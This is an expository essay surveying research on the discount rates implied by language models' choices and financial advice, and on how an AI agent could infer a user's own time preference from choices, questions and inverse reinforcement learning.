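*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses the Kirby questionnaire, a set of 27 choices, such as between $31 today and $85 in seven days. The answers yield a hyperbolic discount rate, k, with delays measured in days. Two small Qwen3 models scored 0.0025 and 0.0016, and a Gemini and a Claude model each scored 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for the human comparison group.

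The models therefore look several times more patient than people, but they are not very patient in absolute terms. If the same curve holds out to a year, a k of 0.0016 makes $1,200 in a year worth $758 today, so even the most patient of these models would take $1,000 today instead. At the human score, the later payment would be worth only $209. The questionnaire contains only small sums, which people discount very steeply.

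The researchers then tried a second method on the Qwen3 models. They kept the immediate sum fixed and varied the later one, up to 20 times the immediate sum, to find where the model would switch between them. With this method, the smaller model's median k was 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human median. For the larger model, they found a switching point in only 8 of the 27 questions.

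Some answers make it doubtful that these two models have a time preference at all. When the smaller model had to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. The larger one, playing the part of a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once, and described this as help with impulse control. The smaller model also argued for taking the money immediately in almost identical words whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but at $925 its final answer was to wait. The researchers did not report this second method for the Gemini and Claude models, which may be more stable.

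They also tested whether models take account of a deadline. Thirty models each answered 960 versions of a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Claude models and a few other frontier systems chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time. Most models failed this test, and most of the small open ones chose correctly less than half the time. One version of Qwen3, given a two-year deadline, chose the payment that would arrive too late 82% of the time.

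Respecting a deadline requires competence but no particular discount rate, so the versions with no deadline are more informative about patience. Anyone who prefers $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months has a yearly discount rate below about 18.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 usually chose the larger sum, whichever option came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it every time when it was listed second but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. The average of those two figures mostly reflects the order of the options, so it is not good evidence of moderate patience.

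Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, compared seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, with survey respondents in 53 countries. They asked how large a payment in one year, and in ten years, would be as good as $100 now. Each model answered 100 times. The median across the seven models was $105 for one year and $259 for ten. Across countries and models together, the medians were $200 and $1,000.

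Two such answers are enough to calculate both parameters of the β–δ model. If $X in one year and $Y in ten years are each as good as $100 now, then 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y. Dividing one equation by the other gives δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), and then β = 100/(δX). The combined medians of $200 and $1,000 give a δ of 0.84 and a β of 0.60, which is strong present bias. The models' medians give a δ of 0.90 and a β of 1.05, which is no present bias.

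Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok find that the models score higher on both β and δ than almost every country. They report a β of 1.13 for Gemini and a δ above 1 for four other models, and take these values as signs of poor reasoning. The δ values above 1 are hard to reconcile with their data, because every model's median answer was at most $110 for one year and at least $150 for ten. By their formula, such answers give a δ of at most 0.97. The comparison with people does not depend on this point, because the models' answers put the compensation for waiting much lower than people's did.

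At 10% interest, $100 grows to $259 in ten years, so some models that gave this figure may have calculated an investment return, although the prompt stated that no calculation was needed. This is a sensible way to compare sums of money for a user who can borrow and lend, for the reasons Fisher gave. But an answer reached this way reflects a guess about market returns and reveals little about how the model would weigh a user's comfort this year against their comfort in ten years.

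Earlier models looked impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. GPT-3.5's choices did not depend on how much larger the later reward was. GPT-4's choices implied discount rates above 100% a year in all 22 languages tested, although it became more patient when it explained its reasoning first. Models went from less patient than people to more patient within about three years, and they may change again.

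### Changing a model's rate

The easiest way to change a model's discount rate is to tell it to be more or less patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models. Each model read a list of eight choices between a small payment soon and a slightly larger one later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the question at which it would start to wait. The study compared the model's discount factors when it was told to be future-oriented and when it was told to be present-oriented. The largest gap the list could detect was 0.33, between factors of 0.62 and 0.95.

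Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to that gap. Several others barely changed, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to think about the future. A user who tells such a model "I care about the long term" might get no change, or the opposite of what they asked for. These models are old and the sums were tiny, so the result is mainly a reason to test current agents before relying on such instructions.

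Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models that they were people living in Iran, the United States or Europe, and no model's patience changed with location. The researchers count this as a failure to personalize, but it seems at least as reasonable to count it in the models' favor, since an agent that inferred a user's discount rate from their nationality would often be wrong. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini did respond to circumstances that matter more, choosing earlier payments in the role of someone living through a disaster and later ones in the role of a finance minister.

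Researchers can also study time preferences by intervening inside a model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* traced a small Qwen3 model's preference between short-term and long-term options to roughly the upper half of its layers. While the model was reading the question, its internal activity distinguished time horizons from seconds to centuries. By the time it began to answer, that activity distinguished little more than sooner from later.

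The team then found a direction in that activity that separates short-term from long-term answers, and added multiples of it while the model was responding. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one rose about 3.4-fold. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and answers to open questions shifted from strategy to immediate problems. Slightly stronger adjustments reduced the quality of the text. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from a single small model. The method only makes the model more or less patient, so a provider could not yet use it to set a specific discount rate, such as 5% a year.

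Further training may allow finer control. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model to have preset levels of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched those levels. The same approach would probably work for a discount rate, so leaving the rate to chance would also be a decision by the provider.

### A lifetime of following GPT-5.2's advice

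In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens to someone who relies on GPT-5.2 for decades, which answers to short questionnaires do not show. They asked a sample of American adults to describe their finances in their own words and to write requests for advice on spending and on investing, and kept the requests of 952 people.

The simulation follows 1,000 imaginary people from age 22, when they have no savings, until they die or reach 90. Each year, the program assigns each person a request written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the numbers changed to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answers the request in 200 words or fewer. A second model converts the answer into dollar amounts to spend and to save in each of four kinds of asset. The program then draws that year's investment returns, pay changes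 and job losses at random.

To express the advice as a discount factor, Choukhmane and colleagues used a standard economic model of a person who plans spending and saving over a lifetime. The model already includes the risks of unemployment, poor investment returns and early death. They solved it for 201 discount factors between 0.8 and 1.2, each combined with 121 levels of risk aversion. They then picked the pair whose results came closest to those of the advice, judged by wealth relative to income during working life and by the share of savings in stocks at nearly every age. For GPT-5.2, the best discount factor was 1.034. (The paper calls this factor β, but it is the yearly factor δ and has nothing to do with present bias.)

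| Model and type of request | Yearly discount factor | Yearly discount rate | Weight of a benefit 40 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, respondents' own words | 1.034 | −3.3% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2, structured request | 0.990 | 1.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, respondents' own words | 1.054 | −5.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, respondents' own words | 1.032 | −3.1% | 3.5 |

A factor above 1 means later consumption counts for more than present consumption. At 1.034, a given improvement in living standards at 65 counts 3.8 times as much as the same improvement at 25. An agent that scheduled holidays on this basis would keep postponing a trip each year until the risk of illness or death outweighed the gain from waiting. Hardly anyone wants that, which raises the question of what in the advice produces the number.

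Most of it comes from heavy saving throughout working life. Employed people in the simulation save 21% of their after-tax earnings in their twenties and are still saving 7% in their early sixties. By then they hold $2.1 million on average and spend about $53,000 a year, which is less than they earn.

The advice is also cautious after retirement. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals are 4% of savings or less, in line with a rule of thumb common among financial advisers. In the economic model, almost nobody withdraws so little. Choukhmane and colleagues left retirement wealth out of the estimate because a model of this kind cannot reproduce a fixed rule. The low withdrawals are therefore additional evidence of excess saving, but they did not contribute to the estimate of 1.034.

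If a 65-year-old has $1 million that earns 2% a year after inflation and withdraws 4% of the balance at the start of each year, she gets $40,000 in the first year and about $24,000 in the 25th, and has $591,000 left at age 90. The same savings could have provided $50,200 every year until then. Some of the unspent money is insurance against living past 90 or poor market returns, but a retiree with a pension and no heirs might well prefer the extra $10,000 at 65.

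Choukhmane and colleagues offer two other explanations for the high discount factor. One is that the advice leaves room for bequests, which their model does not include, though respondents rarely mentioned them in their requests. The other is a kind of paternalism. People tend to save less than their advisers recommend, so an adviser may deliberately recommend saving too much.

If the paternalistic explanation is correct, the same advice becomes harmful when an agent carries it out. Suppose an adviser thinks a client should save 15% of income, expects the client to manage only three-quarters of any target, and therefore recommends 20%. An agent with access to the client's accounts will save the full 20%. Researchers could test the explanation by adding to each request that the user's savings are automatic. If the model had been padding its targets to allow for lapses, it should then recommend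 saving less.

Simple rules of thumb are at least as likely as patience to explain the model's saving advice. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates are multiples of 10%. When simulated people lose their jobs, their income falls by about half and the recommended spending falls by a similar percentage, even though they have plenty of savings. A patient planner would have saved for this situation and would now spend the savings. So a discount factor of 1.034 is a fair summary of how much the advice makes people save, but a poor guide to what the model would recommend in a new situation.

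The results from the structured request support this reading. That request included all the relevant figures, specified the returns and taxes to assume, and instructed GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. The implied discount factor fell to 0.990, equivalent to a rate of about 1%, which is close to the rate assumed for the agent in the earlier example. Withdrawals in retirement rose, and spending fell less after a job loss. Missing information does not seem to have been the main problem, because adding the figures to respondents' own requests changed the advice little. The wording and framing of the request mattered more. Users who can write a request the way an economist would therefore get advice that implies a different discount rate from the advice other users get.

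Even so, many users would be better off following the advice than continuing as they are. In every age group, more than 20% of the respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone has more than that by age 30. The simulated people follow the advice exactly, and Choukhmane and colleagues did not measure how many users would.

### What the wrong rate costs in a simple case

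A two-period example shows how the user's loss depends on the size of the error. Suppose a user has $100,000 to divide between now and a single period 30 years away, with no other income in either. Savings earn 2% a year after inflation. The user's satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what they spend, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The user discounts later satisfaction at 3% a year, which gives the later period a weight of D = 1.03⁻³⁰ = 0.41.

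The user wants to maximize ln(c₁) + D × ln(c₂), where c₁ is spending now and c₂ is spending later. They do this by spending 1/(1 + D) of the money now, or $70,800, and saving the rest. An agent that applies its own rate uses the same formula with a different D. The last column of the table gives the cost of its error, which is how much of the original $100,000 the user could lose and still be as well off as under the agent's division, if they could divide the rest themselves.

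| Rate the agent applies | Spent now | Available in 30 years | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, the user's own | $70,800 | $52,900 | $0 |
| 1.0%, GPT-5.2 with a structured request | $57,500 | $77,000 | $3,700 |
| −3.3%, GPT-5.2 with ordinary requests | $26,800 | $132,500 | $34,200 |
| 10%, an impatient agent | $94,600 | $9,800 | $24,900 |

An agent whose rate is two percentage points too low costs this user less than 4% of their money. The loss grows approximately with the square of the error, so an error about three times as large costs roughly nine times as much. Errors in either direction cost the user money, so an agent cannot play safe by erring on the side of saving.

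The example exaggerates what GPT-5.2's users would lose. Real users have wages and pensions, and the simulated advice never has young people save nearly three-quarters of what they have. The example also assumes that 3% is the right rate for judging the result. If the user would save more on reflection, part of the measured loss would be a benefit.

Even a large difference in rates matters less over short periods. If the second period is a year away and the agent applies −3.3% when the user discounts at 40%, the error costs about $1,700 of the $100,000.

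### The price of an hour's wait

AI agents also decide whether a user gives up comfort or time for money. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) told six models that they managed a user's appointments and had to decide without consulting the user. In one scenario, the user had just arrived at an appointment and could get a partial refund by waiting. The study varied the refund and the wait, and estimated the refund at which each model would accept the offer half of the time.

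For an hour's wait, that price was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, €0.96 for Llama 3.3, €1.82 for DeepSeek V3, €5.32 for GPT-4o, €7.95 for Mixtral and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An agent offered a €5 refund would therefore keep its user in the waiting room for an hour if it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not if it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every model except Mixtral, the price was higher when the user was waiting an hour for a food delivery and had nothing to eat at home. Some models also refused money for waiting zero minutes, apparently because they treated the offer as suspicious.

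Small changes in wording shifted the prices substantially. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's price fell to €2.49 and Gemini's rose to €1.19. Translating the scenario into Chinese raised Llama's price from about €1 to more than €1,000. All six models are now outdated, so these particular prices probably no longer hold.

The prices combine any impatience with the boredom of a waiting room and the value of the user's time, so they are not discount rates. The prompt also gave neither the user's income nor their feelings about waiting. But the agent has no market rate to use for these choices, just as it has none for physiotherapy or a tedious form, and in this experiment the models supplied their own prices.

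### Should the agent's own rate stand?

The best argument for letting an agent use its own discount rate is that the user and provider would know what to expect. A fixed rate treats every user alike, and auditors need to check it only once. It also does not change with the user's mood.

The evidence so far does not support this argument, because language models do not have a fixed discount rate. Estimates vary greatly with the method.

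| Study | Models | Task | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4 | Choose between token payments | Over 100% |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Qwen3, Gemini, Claude | Kirby questionnaire | 58–91% over the first year |
| The same study | Qwen3-4B | Search for the switching point | 657% over the first year (median) |
| Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok | Seven models | Name a sum as good as $100 now | 5% over one year, 10% a year over ten |
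| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Lifetime financial advice | −3.3% |

Some of this variation is legitimate, because the models differ, the Kirby figures extrapolate from delays of less than a year, and a rate for money, unlike one for lifetime consumption, includes market interest. But when Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same request to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended spending for the year still varied, with a median standard deviation of about $3,200.

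A provider could make the agent predictable by writing a discount rate into its instructions and having a program do the arithmetic. But someone would have to choose that rate and justify it, so predictability is an argument for a published default rather than for whatever rate the model picked up in training.

A second argument is that a patient agent is a prudent default. This has some force for people with almost no savings, as the simulated $10,000 buffers suggest. The argument is much weaker for a 62-year-old with $2 million who is still saving, or for someone with ample savings who halves their spending after losing a job, because the prudent choice for these users is to spend more.

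An agent that uses its own rate also needs no personal data. To estimate a user's rate, it would have to ask questions or study their purchases, and some users would rather not allow either. This is an advantage for minor decisions, where the wrong rate does little harm.

Language models already adjust their advice to whatever personal details a request contains. In the GPT-5.2 simulations, a mention of financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by about ten percentage points, which is sensible. But requests from people who had not used AI for financial advice before also led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60, almost entirely because the model advised them to save less. Those users did not ask for a different rate and would have no way of noticing that they had received one.

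The main objection to an agent using its own discount rate is that this imposes a preference nobody chose on many people at once. Around half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use AI tools for financial guidance, according to industry surveys that Choukhmane and colleagues cite. Human advisers also make mistakes, and people choosing for others err in both directions, but those mistakes vary between advisers, while a popular model repeats the same mistake for millions of users. Changing provider may not help, since all three models in the lifetime study gave discount factors above 1 in response to ordinary requests.

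The effects can also reach people who never use an agent. Buchanan and Foster point out that when many people delegate choices in the same market, a model's attitude to risk affects how the economy allocates resources. The same should hold for time preference. If millions of agents saved too much, shops would sell less today and borrowing would probably become cheaper for everybody. Nobody has yet measured such an effect.

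The objection would be much weaker if providers disclosed the rate and let users change it. For a refund on a delayed appointment, a stated default is probably good enough, and few users would want to answer questions about it. For retirement savings, an error of a few percentage points in the rate can cost a user a large part of what the money is worth to them, so the agent should find out what the user wants before it applies any rate. Agency law may require this regardless of the economic argument.

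## Learning a user's discount rate from choices and questions

An agent can learn how its user weighs the future by watching what the user chooses or by asking. Watching takes none of the user's time, and an agent that handles someone's email, purchases and bank account sees far more choices than any experimenter. Agents built on language models already make similar inferences about what a user wants from the request, earlier conversations, past behavior and demographic details, according to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026). But the same choices often fit several explanations, and a helpful agent would act differently depending on which one is true.

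### From choices to a rate

Researchers call the formal version of this task inverse reinforcement learning. The system observes behavior and infers the reward that explains it. It uses a behavioral model, a rule that connects what people want to what they do, to search for the reward and the discount function that make the observed choices most likely. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that designers must either assume the discount rate or fit it along with everything else.

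People don't always pick the option they prefer, so the usual behavioral model includes some noise. If the user can have S dollars now or L dollars in t years, a common formula for the probability of waiting is

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[D(t)u(L) − u(S)]))

Here u(x) is the value to the user of receiving x dollars, D(t) is the discount function, and λ measures how consistently the user picks the better option. A user with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high λ almost always picks the better option.

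Suppose the agent thinks its user's rate is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. It counts value in dollars and sets λ to 0.01. The user then takes $1,000 now over $1,200 in a year. Someone with a 40% rate would do this 81% of the time and someone with a 5% rate only 19% of the time, so the agent should raise its probability for the 40% rate from 50% to 81%. Next, the user agrees to wait a year for $1,500 instead of taking $1,000 now. The formula gives that choice a probability of 67% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one, so the probability of the 40% rate falls to 74%. A real program would consider many rates at once and estimate λ as well, and it would learn less from each choice if the user chose carelessly.

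An agent that acts for its user also loses some of its evidence about the user's discount rate. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent's picture of the user guides its actions, and the results then refine that picture. But once the agent decides how much to save, the user's account history shows the agent's choices. If the agent mistakes those choices for the user's, it will confirm whatever discount rate it assumed at the start.

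### Four explanations of one choice

The calculation above assumed that the user values each extra dollar equally, trusts the payer and has no urgent bills. Without those assumptions, a user might take $1,000 now over $1,200 in a year for at least four reasons.

| Explanation | When $1,000 now is the better choice | What a helpful agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | The user's discount rate is above 20% | Depends on whose rate it should apply |
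| Shortage of cash | A dollar is worth over 1.2 times as much to the user now as in a year | Look for a cheap loan, or take the money this time |
| Distrust | The user sees less than an 83% chance of being paid later | Check the payer |
| Curved utility of money | The discount rate is above 9.5%, for a moderate curve | Try to split the payment between the two dates |

A shortage of cash can look like impatience. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, followed 1,013 households in Mali over three consecutive weeks. The households answered a price list less patiently after a financial setback and more patiently when they had more savings. An agent that measured a household's discount rate just after a setback and kept using it would apply too high a rate once the household had recovered.

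People who differ in patience can also give the same answers. In an example from Dean and Sautmann, two people each earn 3 units in each of two periods and can save or borrow at no interest. One weighs both periods equally and spends 3 units in each. The other gives the later period half the weight and spends 4 units, then 2. Because the second person will be poorer later, an extra unit will be worth twice as much to them then as now, which exactly cancels the lower weight. Both people would therefore choose a small later payment whenever it exceeds the sooner one. Their answers reflect the interest rate, for the reason behind Fisher's separation theorem. An agent with access to their accounts could still tell them apart by how much they spend in each period.

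Experimenters take care to rule out distrust of the payer. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, filled in money orders while participants watched and sealed them in stamped envelopes, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston guaranteed payment. Few everyday payers do as much, so distrust probably affects the choices an agent observes more than those made in experiments.

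Curved utility, where each extra dollar adds less than the one before, reduces the impatience needed to explain the choice, but can't explain it alone because $1,200 is still better than $1,000. If u(x) is proportional to x^(1−γ), the user takes the $1,000 whenever 1 + r is greater than 1.2^(1−γ). When γ = 0, utility is a straight line and r must exceed 20%. When γ = 0.5, r only has to exceed 9.5%. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) estimated the curve for Danish adults from their choices between gambles. Correcting for it cut the average discount rate from 25.2% to 10.1% a year, significantly lower than earlier studies had found.

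That correction assumes that people spend a payment when they receive it. If they spread it over months, or think of it as a small addition to everything else they spend, the curve hardly matters. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants chose an immediate check over a larger one two weeks later, and more than half of them then waited over two weeks to cash it. The true correction for such people is probably small, and their apparent impatience remains puzzling.

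An agent can consider several explanations for a person's choice at once. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) presents a method that uses Bayes' rule to estimate what a person values, while allowing for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Someone who stops at a donut store on the way to another restaurant may love donuts, or may have given in to temptation on seeing them. The method assigns a probability to each explanation, but the estimate depends on which explanations the designer included.

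### Why more data may not settle it

Outside simple choices about money, the agent must infer both what the user enjoys and how the user discounts it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that infinitely many reward functions may fit any observed behavior. For example, someone who is indifferent between all outcomes might do anything.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies how much an observer can learn about people who do not discount exponentially. In its example, someone is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving an event t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the person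 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. At the gym, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The person's behavior depends on how they plan. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never joins. So the agent has to assume both a way of planning and a discount function.

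Suppose it knows both, and the user is naive. The following two sets of values still produce exactly the same behavior.

| User | Buying a membership | Exercising | Later benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1.5 | 1 |

For the second user, joining is worth 1 because owning a membership is pleasant, and exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 at the gym. The first user has the same values at each decision, so the noisy-choice formula gives both users the same probabilities, and no number of observed visits can tell them apart. But a patient agent that weighs every step equally should treat them differently. The first user's total is 13 after joining and exercising, and −1 after joining and going home. The second user's totals are 0.5 and 1.

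Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers almost any task that ends after a limited number of steps, and any case where the agent weighs the first step of delay differently from the user. In these cases, whatever the user's true reward is, another reward fits the same behavior perfectly but leads to different choices under the agent's discounting. This ambiguity is harmless if the agent only has to do what the user would do in the same situation, but it is a serious obstacle if the agent is meant to keep the user's tastes and replace their discount rate with a better one.

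The theorem shows that a misleading reward exists but doesn't show that it is plausible, and other kinds of evidence can rule it out. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant after seeing the same person act in sufficiently different environments, given a standard model of noisy choice with exponential discounting. In the gym case, the agent could check how much the user would give up for the same health benefits without the exercise. The first user would give up as much as 30 for them, and the second only 1.

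A wrong assumption about discounting also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose a user will put up with at most 10 units of tedium today for exercises that prevent back pain later. The user discounts at 40% a year, but the agent assumes 5%. If the benefit comes in a year, the agent infers that it will be worth 10.5 units then, when the true value is 14. If it comes in ten years, the agent infers 16 units, when the true value is 289. The agent would conclude that the user hardly cares about later back pain, although the user cares a great deal and discounts steeply.

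Researchers disagree somewhat about how much small errors in the discount factor matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that standard models cannot guarantee exactly the right behavior if the factor is even slightly wrong, but suggests that nearly equal factors will lead to similar behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a small error in the factor does not guarantee a small error in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about behavioral models in general. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often such problems occur. The back-pain example suggests that the damage is modest over short delays and severe over long ones.

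It is therefore better to estimate the discount factor than to fix it arbitrarily, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) also recommends. In its simulations, the estimates improved when the system observed many experts who pursued the same goal over different horizons. A provider can't simply pool its customers' data this way, because they have different goals.

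### Discounting caused by a blurred view of the future

Even a well-fitted discount function may not reflect a preference. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a person who cares equally about every date but cannot see the future clearly. When this person imagines an event t years away, they form an impression s, equal to the event's true value plus a random error. The variance of the error is σ²t, so it grows with distance. From experience, they also know that events of this kind have an average value μ, with a variance of v. Their best estimate combines the two:

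estimate = μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v

The less the person trusts the impression, the closer the estimate moves to the average. If the average is zero, then on average the person behaves as though the event's value were multiplied by 1/(1 + αt), which is hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.4, a benefit a year away counts for 71% of its true value. The user in the running example, who wants $1,400 in a year instead of $1,000 now, might therefore have no time preference.

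Gabaix and Laibson also prove that a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard noisy-choice model to this person's decisions will recover D(t) and mistake it for a time preference. An AI agent that relied on inverse reinforcement learning could make the same error, and more data would increase its confidence without correcting the error.

An agent that can forecast better than its user should not copy a discount rate that results from the user's imprecise forecasts. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver loses 2 by steering around a distant pothole or 4 by hitting it. Potholes are usually small and hard to judge from far away, so drivers on average expect to lose only 1.3 by hitting it, and they keep going. A self-driving car that had measured the pothole would serve its passenger badly if it imitated them.

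But the agent's own estimates may be imprecise too. It may know more than its user about investment returns and much less about whether the user will want to travel at 70. It should then move its estimates toward the average according to its own uncertainty, not the user's α.

If the average value μ is not zero, the model does not predict discounting for every event. With μ = 1 and α = 0.1, an event worth 3 looks less valuable the further away it is, but one worth 0.5 looks more valuable, and an unpleasant event worth −1 looks attractive when it is more than ten years away. Gabaix and Laibson give reasons why μ is often near zero, such as that good and bad events are both common. They also accept that true time preference and present bias exist alongside imperfect foresight, so the model probably explains only part of most people's impatience.

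Some evidence suggests that poor foresight accounts for a substantial part of the measured discount rate. People choose more patiently when they have an extra hour to think about a decision. When researchers explained to older workers the benefits of delaying Social Security, early retirement fell by four percentage points a year later. Monkeys discount at 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a similar task that resembles foraging. An agent could test for poor foresight by showing the user its forecast and asking again. If the user then becomes willing to wait, at least some of the original rate came from poor foresight. If the answer stays the same, the agent has better reason to treat the rate as a preference.

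### Asking the user

Questions can separate explanations that past choices leave mixed together. A price list cannot do this alone, because it offers only all-or-nothing choices. James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger's convex time budget lets people divide a sum between two dates at several rates of return. If each dollar left for later grows to R dollars, someone with the curved utility described above will choose

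later amount / sooner amount = (D × R)^(1/γ)

Suppose a user has $1,000 to divide between now and a year from now. They take $502 now when each remaining dollar grows to $1.20, and $446 when it grows to $1.50. Only a discount rate of 10% combined with a utility curvature of γ = 0.5 fits both choices. Estimating the rate from a price list without accounting for curvature would have given 21%.

The time budget method still relies on the assumption that people spend the money when they receive it. In one comparison that Cohen and colleagues describe, it predicted people's answers to other questions better than a price list combined with questions about gambles did. But those other questions were similar in form to the time budget, which may have favored it.

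A user's measured discount rate may not predict much of their behavior, whichever method the agent uses to measure it. According to Cohen and colleagues, measured time preferences and self-control explain less than 5% of the differences between people in almost every real behavior studied. An agent that has to set a pension contribution will probably learn more from questions about the pension than from twenty questions about hypothetical payments.

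The simplest of these questions is when the user will need the money. If a user wants to buy a home in two years, the agent can rule out a five-year bond whatever the user's discount rate is. But a stated horizon doesn't determine how to divide money between dates within it, so the agent will still sometimes need a rate.

A standing instruction, such as "Wait up to an hour for a refund of €10 or more," settles a class of decisions without estimating the user's discount rate. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, note that direct instructions work best if users know their own attitudes and can describe them, and that language models tend to apply instructions too broadly. An agent should not, for example, apply the refund rule to a pension. Specifying amounts also seems safer than asking an agent to be patient, since some of the models that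 Mazyaki and colleagues tested barely responded to such requests.

Most people would explain their preferences in conversation, and their reasons can be more useful than a number. "I need it for the rent" suggests a shortage of cash, while "I doubt they'll pay" suggests distrust. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests how well agents learn from such remarks. The agents make schedules for simulated people, each with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. Developers could similarly give simulated users hidden discount rates and check how close an agent's decisions come to the best ones for each user.

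Asking a language model to guess how someone like the user would choose is a poor substitute for learning from the user's own choices and answers. The discount rates in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* varied greatly between trials, and the smaller Qwen3 model gave the risk of inflation over seven days as a reason for impatience. People gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time.

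### How stable the answers are

A measured rate is little use if it changes before the agent applies it. Meier and Sprenger gave the same price lists to low-income people at a Boston tax-assistance center in two consecutive years. About 1,400 people gave usable answers, and the average discount rate hardly changed, but individual answers changed more. Among the roughly 200 people with usable answers in both years, the correlation between years was about 0.5, and 43% switched to the later payment at exactly the same point both times. The World Bank blog post *How stable are time preferences* gives the correlation for the discount factor as 0.4.

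For half of these people, the monthly discount factor differed by no more than 0.025 between the two years. Even that difference can be large in yearly terms, since a monthly factor of 0.95 implies a yearly rate of 85% and one of 0.975 implies 36%. An agent that relied on last year's answers could be far off even for someone in this more stable half.

Meier and Sprenger found no link between these changes and changes in income, employment or family, and suggest that the changes may be due to error. Dean and Sautmann's findings from Mali seem to conflict with this, but they collected data every week and could see effects of a setback that a yearly survey would miss. Cohen and colleagues report that the return people in the United States required for waiting rose by 35 percentage points between 1972 and 1974 as inflation changed, and fell for households whose finances improved. An agent should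 probably average out small fluctuations and measure again after a job loss or a jump in prices.

Discount rates also differ between kinds of decision. Cohen and colleagues report an average yearly rate of 11% inferred from workers' choices between jobs with different risks of death, and 15% from choices between cars with different fuel costs. In the chocolate experiment, rates for food were only weakly linked to rates for money. The extra weight that low-income people gave to immediate money differed before and after payday, but their choices about real work showed no significant difference. Answers to questions about chores may therefore be less affected by a temporary shortage of cash, but an agent can't assume that they apply to savings.

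### Borrowing a method from risk

Developers face a similar problem when they decide how much risk an agent should take for its user. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss three positions from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, which correspond closely to the candidate discount rates. The first is that an agent may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including its own. The second is that it must use the attitude that some outside standard requires, and the third is that it should defer to the user's attitude.

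Clatterbuck and colleagues reject fitting a precise risk model to choices between hypothetical gambles, because people's answers vary with the method, the stakes and the wording. General self-reports are more reliable. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, a simple question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly good indication of behavior. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then matching them to one of five ready-made agents. The most cautious agent would get its user to the airport six hours before an international flight, and the boldest would get its user there one hour before. Each agent could then adjust to the user within one area, such as travel, without applying what it learned there to another, such as investments.

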